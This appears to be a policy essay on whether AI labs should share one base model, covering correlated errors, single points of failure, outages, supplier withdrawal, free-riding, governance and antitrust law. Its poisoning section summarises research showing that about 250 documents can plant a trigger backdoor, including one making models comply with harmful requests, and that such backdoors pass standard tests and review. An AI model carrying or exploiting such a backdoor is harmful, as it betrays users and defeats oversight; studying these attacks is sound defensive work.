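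Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how Jiang's team measured convergence. The team used a similarity score of 0.8 as a threshold, but 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas passed it because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains. This uniformity seems easy to reduce, since changing the prompt made the responses more varied.

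### What a common base adds

So the labs' existing models are already well below the top row of the first table. A consortium would have to work out how much further down a common base would move them.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) is one of the more direct tests of whether models built on one base fail together. It divides the rate at which every model fails the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. For example, if three banks' models each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would result in all three rejecting the same 0.1%. If the actual figure is 0.5%, the measure is 5.

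Researchers first tested the effect of shared training data. Using census and credit records, they trained some models on the same people's records and others on separate samples from the same population. The models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people. They were about as accurate as the others, so a lab that measured only accuracy would have missed the difference.

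Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether models built on a shared base fail together. They trained some models from scratch to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and built others on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. The models trained from scratch failed together more, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that models that had seen only celebrity photographs learned the quirks of that collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this.

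This is probably weak evidence about frontier labs, whose separate bases all have broad training. The experiment is more useful for deciding how members should tune a shared base. Models made by retraining all of CLIP's weights failed together less than models made by training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged CLIP. With RoBERTa, a language model, the classifier-only versions again failed together the most. But versions that kept 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged failed together about as often as versions with all the weights retrained, so the share of weights two models have in common is a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

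Three more recent studies compare closely related models with others.

| Study | What it measured | Related models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two wrong models gave the same answer | 47% (same architecture) | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.36 to 0.39 (two tuned copies of one base) | 0.24 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Correlation of errors | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 |

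*Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Like the other two, it found that unrelated models share many errors and related models share even more. In Kim's data, models with different architectures agreed 27 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random, and sharing an architecture added about 8 points.

The comparisons are rough because models in one family often come in several sizes, which share a design and much of their training data but not their weights. Only one pair, in Hossain's study, clearly started from the same base. The two copies' further training differed only in its random starting point, so Aster's and Birch's models would probably be less alike.

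The effect can be much larger for some pairs of models. In Kim's study, a Meta language model and an image-handling model built on top of it gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. That is probably close to the maximum, since a developer can add vision without changing much about how a model handles text. But models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A lab that buys from two suppliers for safety may not know whether their models are different.

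A few results point the other way. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, tested the hypothesis that a judge from another family would make more independent errors. But the errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes.

The correlations in the table also allow a rough estimate for grave faults. If two models each have a chance p of a fault, then:

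chance that both are faulty = p² + correlation × p(1 − p)

If each model has a 1% chance of being faulty, two independent models would both be faulty 0.01% of the time. With the correlation of 0.24 that Hossain and colleagues found between different models, that rises to 0.25%. With a correlation of about 0.375, the middle of the range for two copies of one base, it rises to 0.38%. So the similarity between separately built models makes a double failure about 25 times as likely, and a common base raises the likelihood by roughly half again. Joint testing would have to cut each model's risk by about a third to offset the increase from the common base.

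This estimate relies on one small study of models choosing between answers, so it only roughly indicates the scale of the problem. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would take five bases, give each the same five kinds of post-training, and compare how often the 25 resulting models failed together.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms and independent rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When the firms used a variety of real models, around 20% got none, and if every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. For derivatives of one base, the figure would presumably fall between 20% and 75%. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job.

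In the simulation, the firms that hired the best applicants used the latest model from each AI company. These models were more alike than a random selection of models, but also more accurate. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. But applicants did better on average in that case, because those who got offers got several and could choose the job they liked most.

### Ordinary mistakes and hidden faults

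Researchers can study wrong answers to test questions because models give many of them, but rare, serious faults may have quite different causes. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim about two medicines, the claim will probably get into every lab's base model, so building separate bases would do little to prevent the error. An accident in one training run, such as a corrupted file or an odd behavior that reinforcement learning happened to strengthen, is less likely to affect two bases in the same way.

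Some hidden faults may depend almost entirely on shared weights. In the owl experiment, the model's preference for owls mostly failed to pass to a model with a different base. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that inputs designed to fool one model are more likely to fool another when the two share more structure. Using several bases could protect against faults like these much more than the results for ordinary mistakes suggest.

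A lab that wants a second model to check its own should therefore test how the two fail, rather than assume that models from different companies fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried a method that needs only the models' written answers. They compressed pairs of answers together, much as a zip program compresses files, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space together than two texts with different ones. They then corrected for how often each character appeared to get a measure of how differently two models write.

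They then gave 38 models ten unrelated tests. On a measure of how often pairs failed together, where 0 is the level expected by chance, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the pairs that wrote most differently scored 0.086. Pairs whose answers were most similar in meaning scored nearly the same as pairs whose answers were least similar. The link between similar writing and shared failures was modest overall, but a lab could use it to narrow down a long list of possible reviewers before running more expensive tests.

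A consortium could also pay for a second base, which would make it less likely that every lab's model is faulty but more likely that some are. Suppose three of the five labs use one base and two use the other, each base has a 1% chance of a grave fault, and the labs add none of their own. If faults in the two bases were independent, the chance that all five models are faulty would fall from 1% to 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.24 between those faults, it would fall only to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one model is faulty would rise from 1% to about 1.75%.

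## The shared base as a single point of failure

Most of the faults described in the previous section come from accidents in training. A consortium also has to plan for saboteurs, thieves, botched releases and sponsors who lose interest. Any of these could affect every member through the shared base, which makes it a single point of failure, a part whose loss or corruption can disable everything that depends on it.

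Few of these events would stop every product at once. The effect on Aster's coding agent and Birch's medical assistant depends on what goes wrong and on whether the labs hold the weights themselves or use a hosted base over the internet.

| Event | What reaches the derivatives | If members hold the weights | If the base is hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data or a harmful update | The fault, in every product built on a later version | Products keep running, with the fault | Products keep running, with the fault |
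| Theft of the weights | Nothing directly, but the thief can search the common ancestor for weaknesses | Products keep running | Products keep running |
| A defective release | The defect, in products that move to the new version | Products on the old version keep running | All may fail together if the host replaces the old version |
| Withdrawal of funding, hosting or access | No more improvements | Products keep running | Products may stop at once |

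The members might not notice a theft, because it changes nothing in their products. Meta's first Llama model leaked within a week of its release in February 2023, according to a newsletter essay by thesynthesisai in *The Open Secret*. A thief with a copy of W can test attacks on it in private, as often as necessary, and then use the successful ones on Aster's and Birch's customers. If the consortium publishes its weights, only the members' own updates are left to steal, so this danger mostly applies to closed bases such as the one in Brundage's plan.

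### Poisoned training data

Labs pretrain on text from the public web, so anyone who can edit a web page could influence a base model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text an attacker would need. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

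Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The documents gave the models a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Here, the models wrote gibberish after a certain phrase and otherwise behaved normally.

At every size tested, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, though 100 were not. The number stayed the same even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

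In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The largest model in the study was far smaller than frontier models, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Teaching an agent to sabotage one company's software, for example, might take many more documents. Backdoors can survive some later training, but training on clean data weakened them in one of the experiments. Earlier research on whether they survive post-training is inconclusive.

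The risk the study describes applies to separate bases as well as shared ones. If the poisoned pages are public, five labs may all collect them, so an attacker can reach five bases with no more effort than one. A shared base adds another route for attack, because dozens of members supply data and each has employees and contractors who might tamper with it. Tampered data from a small member could do as much harm as tampered data from a large one.

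This applies fairly directly to a joint run on pooled data, such as NVIDIA's. Project Tapestry instead merges its members' updates, and averaging them dilutes whatever only one member contributes. Souly and colleagues did not test merged updates.

### A defective release

The best-documented example of a faulty release that many organisations adopted at once comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows and receives small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed computers around the world.

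According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file made the program check the 21st item in a list that had only 20. The program read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had tested this type of file, and several earlier ones had worked. But the test files and those early releases accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it. The software that checked the new file was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 items.

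CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. But withdrawing it didn't repair computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to apply the fix by hand on each machine unless they could automate it. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

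Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of those machines ran critical services, so the outage was more serious than that percentage suggests. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 American hospitals with available data. About 58% of the services it timed recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. The researchers scanned the hospitals' systems from outside, so they could have missed internal failures or counted disruptions that had other causes.

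A shared base would probably spread a defect more slowly. Suppose version 7 of W sometimes drops the decimal point in a dose, turning 2.5 milligrams into 25. Aster and Birch would each need weeks or months to repeat their post-training on version 7, so one might find the problem before the other had switched. This delay protects members only if somebody notices the defect in the meantime, and a wrong dose may look normal to a tired nurse, whereas a crash is obvious within minutes.

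### When the supplier leaves

Developers and researchers built thousands of applications and projects on Meta's Llama models, according to The Next Web (2026). On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers who had built on the open weights. Their products still worked because they had copies of the weights, but they could no longer count on being able to upgrade to a better Llama.

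Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised new open models, and in August Meta released a series called Glimmer. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) explains that Meta distilled these smaller models from Muse Spark. The gap lasted only four months, though nobody outside Meta could have known that in April. Developers who switched to Glimmer would also have to repeat their tuning.

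Companies that tune a hosted model are more exposed because they never receive the weights. OpenAI shuts down customers' tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models. If Birch had tuned GPT-4o, its assistant would stop working on 14 January 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the date, unless Birch could arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI promises at least three or six months' notice for most models, but it can shut them down sooner for safety or legal reasons.

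A host can also replace the model while the product keeps running. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December Google would redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. Birch might prefer an outage, because its doctors would have approved the old model's answers but not the new one's.

The coding company Cursor nearly lost a supplier because it changed owners. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It proposed to end access on 12 November and would not provide new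 models before then.

Cursor was fairly well prepared to lose OpenAI's models. In The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, though he also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own models, built from Kimi's weights, which OpenAI could not withdraw.

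According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), users who wanted OpenAI's models could have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent requests, but not for autocomplete or background agents.

OpenAI did not cut off access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November without setting a new one. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, described in The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The product, now called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains the GPT-6 family, with stronger protections for how customers use the models and their outputs. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. A lab that had built its only product on one hosted base would have fared much worse that autumn, even if it had also kept its access.

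### Catching a fault early

A consortium can start by recording where each piece of training data came from and which versions of the base used it. If the maintainer learns that someone tampered with a medical website in March, it can use these records to identify the versions trained on the site's pages and the members to warn. The records don't show whether a page is malicious, since a poisoned page can come from a respectable site. When a member trains on private data that never leaves its servers, the maintainer has to trust the member's records.

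Even so, defenders have an advantage. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A maintainer that has thrown away the data loses much of this advantage.

Reviewing updates before merging them should catch clumsy mistakes, such as an update that makes the base worse at arithmetic. A backdoor is harder to find. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and they still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing. A reviewer would have to suspect a backdoor and look for it. If the consortium uses secure aggregation, the search would be even harder.

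Releasing a new version in stages can catch some of what the review missed. After the outage, CrowdStrike began trying each new file on a small group of machines and waiting for results before moving to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install it. A staged release would almost certainly have exposed the fault in the July file, because the first group of machines would have started crashing straight away.

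For rarer faults, the size of the trial matters. If a fault affects a fraction f of answers and the trial covers n answers, then:

chance that the fault appears at least once = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the shared base model drops a decimal point in one answer in a million, a trial of 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including such an error, and a trial of 3 million has about a 95% chance. Someone also has to recognise the answer as wrong. A trial would probably never reveal a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

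### Going back to an older version

Old versions are easy to store, since a base with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. But Aster can't use an old base in its product without adding its own tuning, so it should save each tuned model as well as each version of W. It also has to keep the surrounding software able to run the old model.

Restoring an old version of the base helps only if that version predates the fault. If a harmful update entered in the third round of merging and the maintainer finds it after the tenth, the last clean version is from round two. Returning to it discards everything the members contributed in the eight rounds since.

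The maintainer might hope to subtract the harmful update and keep the rest, but later training has adjusted the model around it. Take the earlier toy model, which multiplies two weights that both start at 1:

1. A harmful update raises the first weight to 2, so the output is 2.
2. Later, honest training aims for an output of 6. It leaves the first weight alone and raises the second to 3.
3. The maintainer subtracts the harmful update, which returns the first weight to 1. The output is now 3.

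Subtracting the harmful update also damages the honest training, because that training depended on the update. Without the harmful update, honest training would have raised the second weight to 6. In a real consortium, members may also have trained on text that the faulty base generated, so their data may contain traces of the fault.

The reliable fix is to go back to version two and repeat rounds three to ten without the harmful update. If the rounds are equally long, that takes 80% of the computing used so far. Every member would also have to take part again, including any that have since deleted their data or left. Researchers are developing methods that need less computing, called machine unlearning, but the maintainer would still need to show that the fault was gone, not just harder to trigger.

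FlexOlmo largely avoids this problem because each data owner has its own expert, which the maintainer can remove.

### A second base in reserve

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that the outage did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, which did not use the faulty file. But these computers were no help to a hospital whose programs ran only on Windows, because a reserve has to be ready before the failure.

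For an AI lab, being ready to switch to a second base costs much more than having a spare file of weights. In the invented example from the section on costs, five labs shared a base that cost 40, so each paid 8. A second base at the same price would cost each lab another 8. But each lab was also spending 60 on post-training and other development, and it might have to repeat much of that work to get an equally good product from the second base.

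A lab could save money by preparing a simpler backup. Birch might tune an existing open-weights model to handle only urgent questions, and send it a small share of real traffic so staff know it works. Cursor got similar protection by using several suppliers.

How the reserve needs to differ from the main base depends on the risk. A second base from another maintainer protects against withdrawal even if the two models are very similar. It offers less protection against poisoned web pages if both maintainers collected the same pages.

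### One guarded base or five

Supporters of a shared base can reply that five labs working separately may each guard their models badly. If they pooled their security staff and budgets, they could afford better locks, more careful data checks and longer trials. This argument is quite convincing for a small developer like Birch, which might have nobody working full-time on security, but less so for the largest labs, which can already pay for strong protection.

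Pooling helps most against theft, but only if few places hold the weights, so that thieves have fewer targets. If only the maintainer holds them, however, it can cut members off. The consortium could leave a sealed copy with a trusted third party, to be released to members if the maintainer stops hosting the model, much as software companies do with source code. Each extra copy would also have to be guarded.

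Better guarding might make poisoned data and defective releases less common, but as the calculation with five labs showed, the chance that every model is faulty could still be higher than with separate bases. A base used by every lab would also attract more determined attackers. Guarding can't prevent a sponsor from changing its plans, and having five suppliers protects labs against that better than having one.

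Researchers could test much of this with models as small as those in the poisoning study. One team would plant harmless faults in the data for a single base with a large security budget and for five bases that split the same budget. Defenders would then search for the faults. The researchers would count how many faults the defenders missed, how many survived realistic post-training, and how often the same fault got into several of the separate bases. Break-in tests on the same budgets would show whether pooling makes theft harder.

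The labs would also need to know how quickly they could recover. As a drill, a consortium could declare the current base unusable and time how long each member takes to move its product to an old version or a reserve. Depending on one base might be a reasonable risk if most members needed an afternoon, but if they needed three months, the consortium would have good reason to pay for a second base and keep products running on it.

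## Who would pay, who would decide, and what competition law allows

A reserve base, staged releases and recovery drills would protect every member of a consortium, so each member would like the others to pay for them. Members would have the same incentive to free-ride on the shared base itself, benefiting from it without helping to pay for it.

### Ten firms and a billion dollars

Suppose a base model costs $1 billion and is worth $300 million to each of ten firms. Together they gain a net $2 billion by building it. If they split the cost equally, each pays $100 million and comes out $200 million ahead. But if they publish the weights, a firm that paid nothing also gets the full $300 million.

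| Firms that pay | Gain for each payer | Gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 million | – |
| 9 | $189 million | $300 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 4 | $50 million | $300 million |
| 3 | Loss of $33 million | $300 million |

The project is worthwhile for the firms that pay for it if at least four of the ten do. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait and see whether four others will pay, but if all ten wait, nobody builds the model.

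The firms could sign a contract that takes effect only if all ten join. A firm that refused would lose its $200 million gain. But the other nine would still gain $189 million each by going ahead without it, so the firm might not believe that they would abandon the project.

Free-riding matters much less if the base is worth more than $1 billion to one firm. If a new open model led to an extra $1.5 billion in chip sales at almost no extra cost, a chipmaker would pay for the whole model and let everyone else use it. This is roughly NVIDIA's position in the Nemotron Coalition. Governments can also pay, since they can tax everyone who benefits. India's BharatGen combines public funding with national computing, according to AI Alliance. But a group of governments faces the same free-riding problem, because each can wait for the others to pay.

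### What payers could get in return

Lambert proposed discouraging free-riding by giving paying members early access and some influence over the design. In the example, the tenth firm must decide whether to pay $100 million for a base that the other nine will build anyway. If the base stays useful for 18 months and earns the firm the same amount each month, a six-month delay would cost it $100 million, the same as joining. The consortium would therefore have to hold the weights back for more than six months to make joining worthwhile. A shorter delay would be enough if most of the value came early, for example because better models kept appearing.

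A common way to reward partners who also compete is to give some of them results before others. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) models research groups that pool data but want to publish first. It compares each group's reward, which depends on its place in the order of publication, with what the group could get by publishing alone. Labs in a consortium would make a similar comparison, and a strong lab will leave if its place in the queue is worth less than its own model.

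Influence over the design appeals mainly to firms with unusual needs, such as Birch, which wants more Tamil text in the pretraining data. But each time the design changes to suit Birch, Aster may value its own membership less.

Members-only use would stop free-riding almost completely, because a firm outside the consortium would get nothing. But it would shut out firms that could use the base at no cost to anyone. If an eleventh firm valued the base at $60 million, it would refuse to pay an equal share, which would be $91 million, even though everybody would be better off if it joined for $50 million. The consortium could set fees by size, or charge only large businesses. Either way, it would have to stop members from leaking the weights. *Paid with Models* (2024), which studies contracts that reward contributors with models rather than money, notes that models are relatively cheap to copy.

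Each member could instead receive a model that matches its contribution. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020), a central party trains a separate model for each contributor and varies how much of the pooled data goes into it, so a firm that contributes little gets a weaker model. This is fair in one sense, but Birch would join largely to get a better model than its own data could produce. The members would also no longer share one base model.

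*To Achieve Truly Generalist Models, We Need to Incentivize Collaboration*, a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, proposes sharing revenue instead. It argues that a model combining several specialists could match or beat each of them at everything, but that the parties with the data, weights, computing power and customers will cooperate only if the split seems fair. It starts from the Shapley value, a game-theory method that pays each contributor the average value it adds across every order in which the contributors could join.

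For example, imagine a hosted base earns $30 million a year by itself, $90 million with Aster's coding improvements, $60 million with Birch's medical ones and $120 million with both. Without the base, the improvements earn nothing.

- Aster adds $60 million if the base is already there and nothing if it isn't. The base comes before Aster in half of the possible orders, so Aster gets $30 million.
- Birch adds $30 million or nothing, and gets $15 million.
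- The maintainer of the base gets the remaining $75 million.

The method requires working out what every possible group of contributors would earn. With 20 contributors there are over a million groups, and training a model for each is impractical, so a real scheme would have to rely on estimates. Contributors could also cheat, for example by submitting the same data twice. If a fund pays $60 million for a dataset that two members both hold, each gets $30 million. If one of them registers its copy twice under different names, it gets $40 million. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes duplicating data as a way to inflate a reward, and adding noise as a way to keep others from benefiting. It concludes that whoever sets the data's value must use some information that no contributor has, such as a hidden test.

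Sharing revenue also requires a source of revenue. The position paper suggests building the payments into the platforms that host models and sell access to them. This could work for a hosted base, but an open base, which anyone can download, earns little for its builders. Early access and a sponsor with its own reasons to pay look more practical for an open base.

### Five decisions and four ways to make them

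Paying members will expect a say in at least five matters:

- **Data:** what goes into pretraining, and how much of each language or subject
- **Values:** which rules of conduct the builders train into the base
- **Updates:** whose changes to merge, refuse or later remove
- **Release:** when members, and perhaps the public, get a new version
- **Stopping:** when to pause or abandon a training run

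The table compares four ways a consortium could make decisions if one sponsor paid $550 million and nine other members paid $50 million each.

| System | Who wins a dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | Any six members | Six small members who paid 30% of the cost can overrule everyone else |
| Votes by contribution | The sponsor, every time | The other nine votes never matter |
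| Appointed maintainers | The engineers in charge | Members may struggle to check or replace them |
| Lead sponsor | The sponsor, without a vote | Unhappy members can only leave |

When votes are weighted by contribution, a member's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes, even without a dominant sponsor. If three members hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two of them make a majority, so the member with 2% has as much power as each of the others. The consortium could require a majority of members as well as a majority of the weighted votes. That would protect large and small members from each other, but either group could block any change.

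No single system suits all five decisions. Members can debate the share of Tamil text in the training data for weeks before a run starts, but they must respond to a fault during the run within hours. If a run costs $300 million over 100 days, each idle day wastes $3 million. A sensible rule would let the engineers stop a run for technical reasons and let any two members pause it for, say, three days if they see signs that the model has a dangerous skill. A longer pause would need a vote, because otherwise members could use safety as an excuse to delay a rival.

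Tapestry's planners lean towards letting maintainers decide which updates to accept. At the Paris workshop, according to AI Alliance, Dean Wampler discussed giving reviewers rights like those of open-source maintainers and letting the project remove individual updates afterwards. Technically skilled reviewers would probably judge an update better than fifty voting members could, but they would have considerable power over a small member. If they refused Birch's Tamil updates in every round, Birch would keep its own model, and the shared base would stay bad at Tamil.

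### Anti-capture and the right to fork

Tapestry's "anti-capture" principle is meant to keep a member from losing what the project gave it because someone else changed course. Each member keeps its own copy of the base model, so a member that dislikes the consortium's decisions can fork the model.

Forks restrain the people who run open-source projects. In 2023 the software company HashiCorp put Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud computing, under a more restrictive licence. Several companies that depended on the tool took the last open version and now maintain it together as OpenTofu. To do this they needed to pay some engineers, but anyone who forks a frontier base model will sooner or later need another very expensive training run, even though they can keep using and tuning the existing model.

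In the ten-firm example, a firm acting alone has little bargaining power. If Birch leaves, the other nine each pay about $11 million more for the next base, which they would barely notice, and Birch can't replace the base for the $300 million it is worth to each firm. Three firms leaving together would each have to pay $333 million, so their threat to leave would also be weak. But four firms could build their own base and still gain. Their departure would cost each of the remaining six about $67 million, which would give the six a reason to negotiate.

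So the right to fork gives real power to a large member or a group of smaller ones, but a single member that can't afford the next training run only gains time. Birch could keep its clinics running while it looked for another supplier, and could improve its fork with continued pretraining, which costs far less than training a new base. A group that wanted to build a successor would also need the training code, records of the data and people who know how to use them, so the consortium should provide these along with the weights.

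Tapestry's technical design can ensure that a member keeps the copy it already has, but not that anyone will build or share the next version. Birch would still want a contract guaranteeing, for example, the next two versions at a fixed price.

### NVIDIA's three roles

A member's ability to leave the Nemotron Coalition also depends on NVIDIA's other businesses. NVIDIA pays for the shared base model and sells most of the chips that a departing member would need to train its own base model. It has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers most often publish and find open models.

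NVIDIA announced its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face on 3 September 2026, but the deal hasn't closed. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a late-October Reuters report published by NDTV, gives the first half of 2027 as NVIDIA's expected closing date. It also reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

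Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has 18 million users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*. NVIDIA is already one of the largest contributors, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang's promise that nobody will need NVIDIA's computing to build on the site or deploy through it. Some commentators replied that NVIDIA could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips.

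The Justice Department's wider investigation of NVIDIA is at least as relevant to coalition members. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have explored whether NVIDIA unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and certain other processors. If a supplier can give loyal customers more of its scarce chips, a member might hesitate to start a rival base model even though no contract forbids it. NDTV's report notes that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and neither report mentions any pressure on coalition members.

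Members can use competing chips from Google or AMD, and anybody can host the weights on another website. But moving a large training run to unfamiliar chips takes time and skill, and a fork that few developers can find will attract few partners. A coalition member that wants the option to leave should check now and then that it can run the base on another chipmaker's hardware.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, used to be wary of this kind of dependence. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that he turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before and called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI. NVIDIA says he then approached Huang about the sale. Hugging Face's users had no vote on it, and a coalition's members might not get one if their sponsor changed its plans.

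### Joint research and cartels

How competition law treats an agreement between rivals depends on what they agree to do. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, almost automatically. They judge most joint research by its effects, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better or cheaper product.

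| What rivals agree on | Usual position in US law |
|---|---|
| Sharing the cost of one base and its tests | Lawful unless the harm to competition outweighs the benefits |
| Exchanging technical details of attacks on their models | Rarely a problem |
| When to release the joint base | Normally part of the research project |
| How fast each may train its own models, or when each may release them | Serious risk |
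| Prices, customers or sales volumes for their own products | Almost always illegal |

Five labs could therefore build a base together and sell rival products made from it. If they also agreed to charge at least $30 a month for those products, the joint research would not make that agreement legal. A consortium needs to keep discussions about the shared base separate from discussions about members' products and prices. This is hard because engineers planning the base will naturally want to know what each member intends to build with it and when.

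The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984 and later extended to joint production, gives joint projects some protection under antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying project by its effects on competition and can't condemn it automatically. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins a lawsuit over the notified activities can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The members would still owe legal fees.

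The Act does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect secrets they have shared. So it would probably not cover a promise by members not to pretrain their own base models. People who want a shared base for safety reasons may want that promise, because without it the number of separate attempts to build a powerful AI might not fall.

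European Union law has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts whole categories of agreement. The current exemption for research and development took effect in July 2023. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign, so three firms with 15% each would not qualify. Partners that don't compete, as Aster and Birch probably don't, qualify without a market-share test while the research lasts. If they exploit the results jointly, they remain free of the test for seven years from the first sale.

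An agreement between companies whose combined market share is above 25% can still be legal, but they have to show that it brings real benefits, that customers get a fair share of them, that each restriction is necessary, and that plenty of competition remains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to show all this. Much would depend on how regulators defined the market, since the labs' combined share of "AI assistants" might be very different from their share of "software for writing code".

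Even small consortia must meet conditions to qualify for the exemption. Members can't fix prices or limit output, and they must remain free to do independent research in unrelated fields and, once the joint project ends, in the same field. Every member must have full access to the final results. A scheme that gave small contributors deliberately weaker models might fail that last condition.

Some of the remedies for free-riding therefore increase the legal risk. Restricting the base to members could shut rivals out of something they need, whereas they would have little to complain about if anyone could download it. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter essay by aicentral, describes a similar dispute over Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for security holes in critical infrastructure. Critics have argued that this exclusive access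 may itself break the Sherman Act.

American companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Under those guidelines, a research collaboration was normally safe if at least three independent rivals were able and willing to do similar work. A consortium of the three leading labs might have met that test, but only narrowly, if officials had counted Meta, SpaceXAI and a Chinese developer as rivals.

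The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. aicentral reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research, the same as in Europe. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 the debate shifted from joint research to whether labs should jointly slow AI development. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. He asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

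Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Business Today, he thought the three could work together on safety without one.

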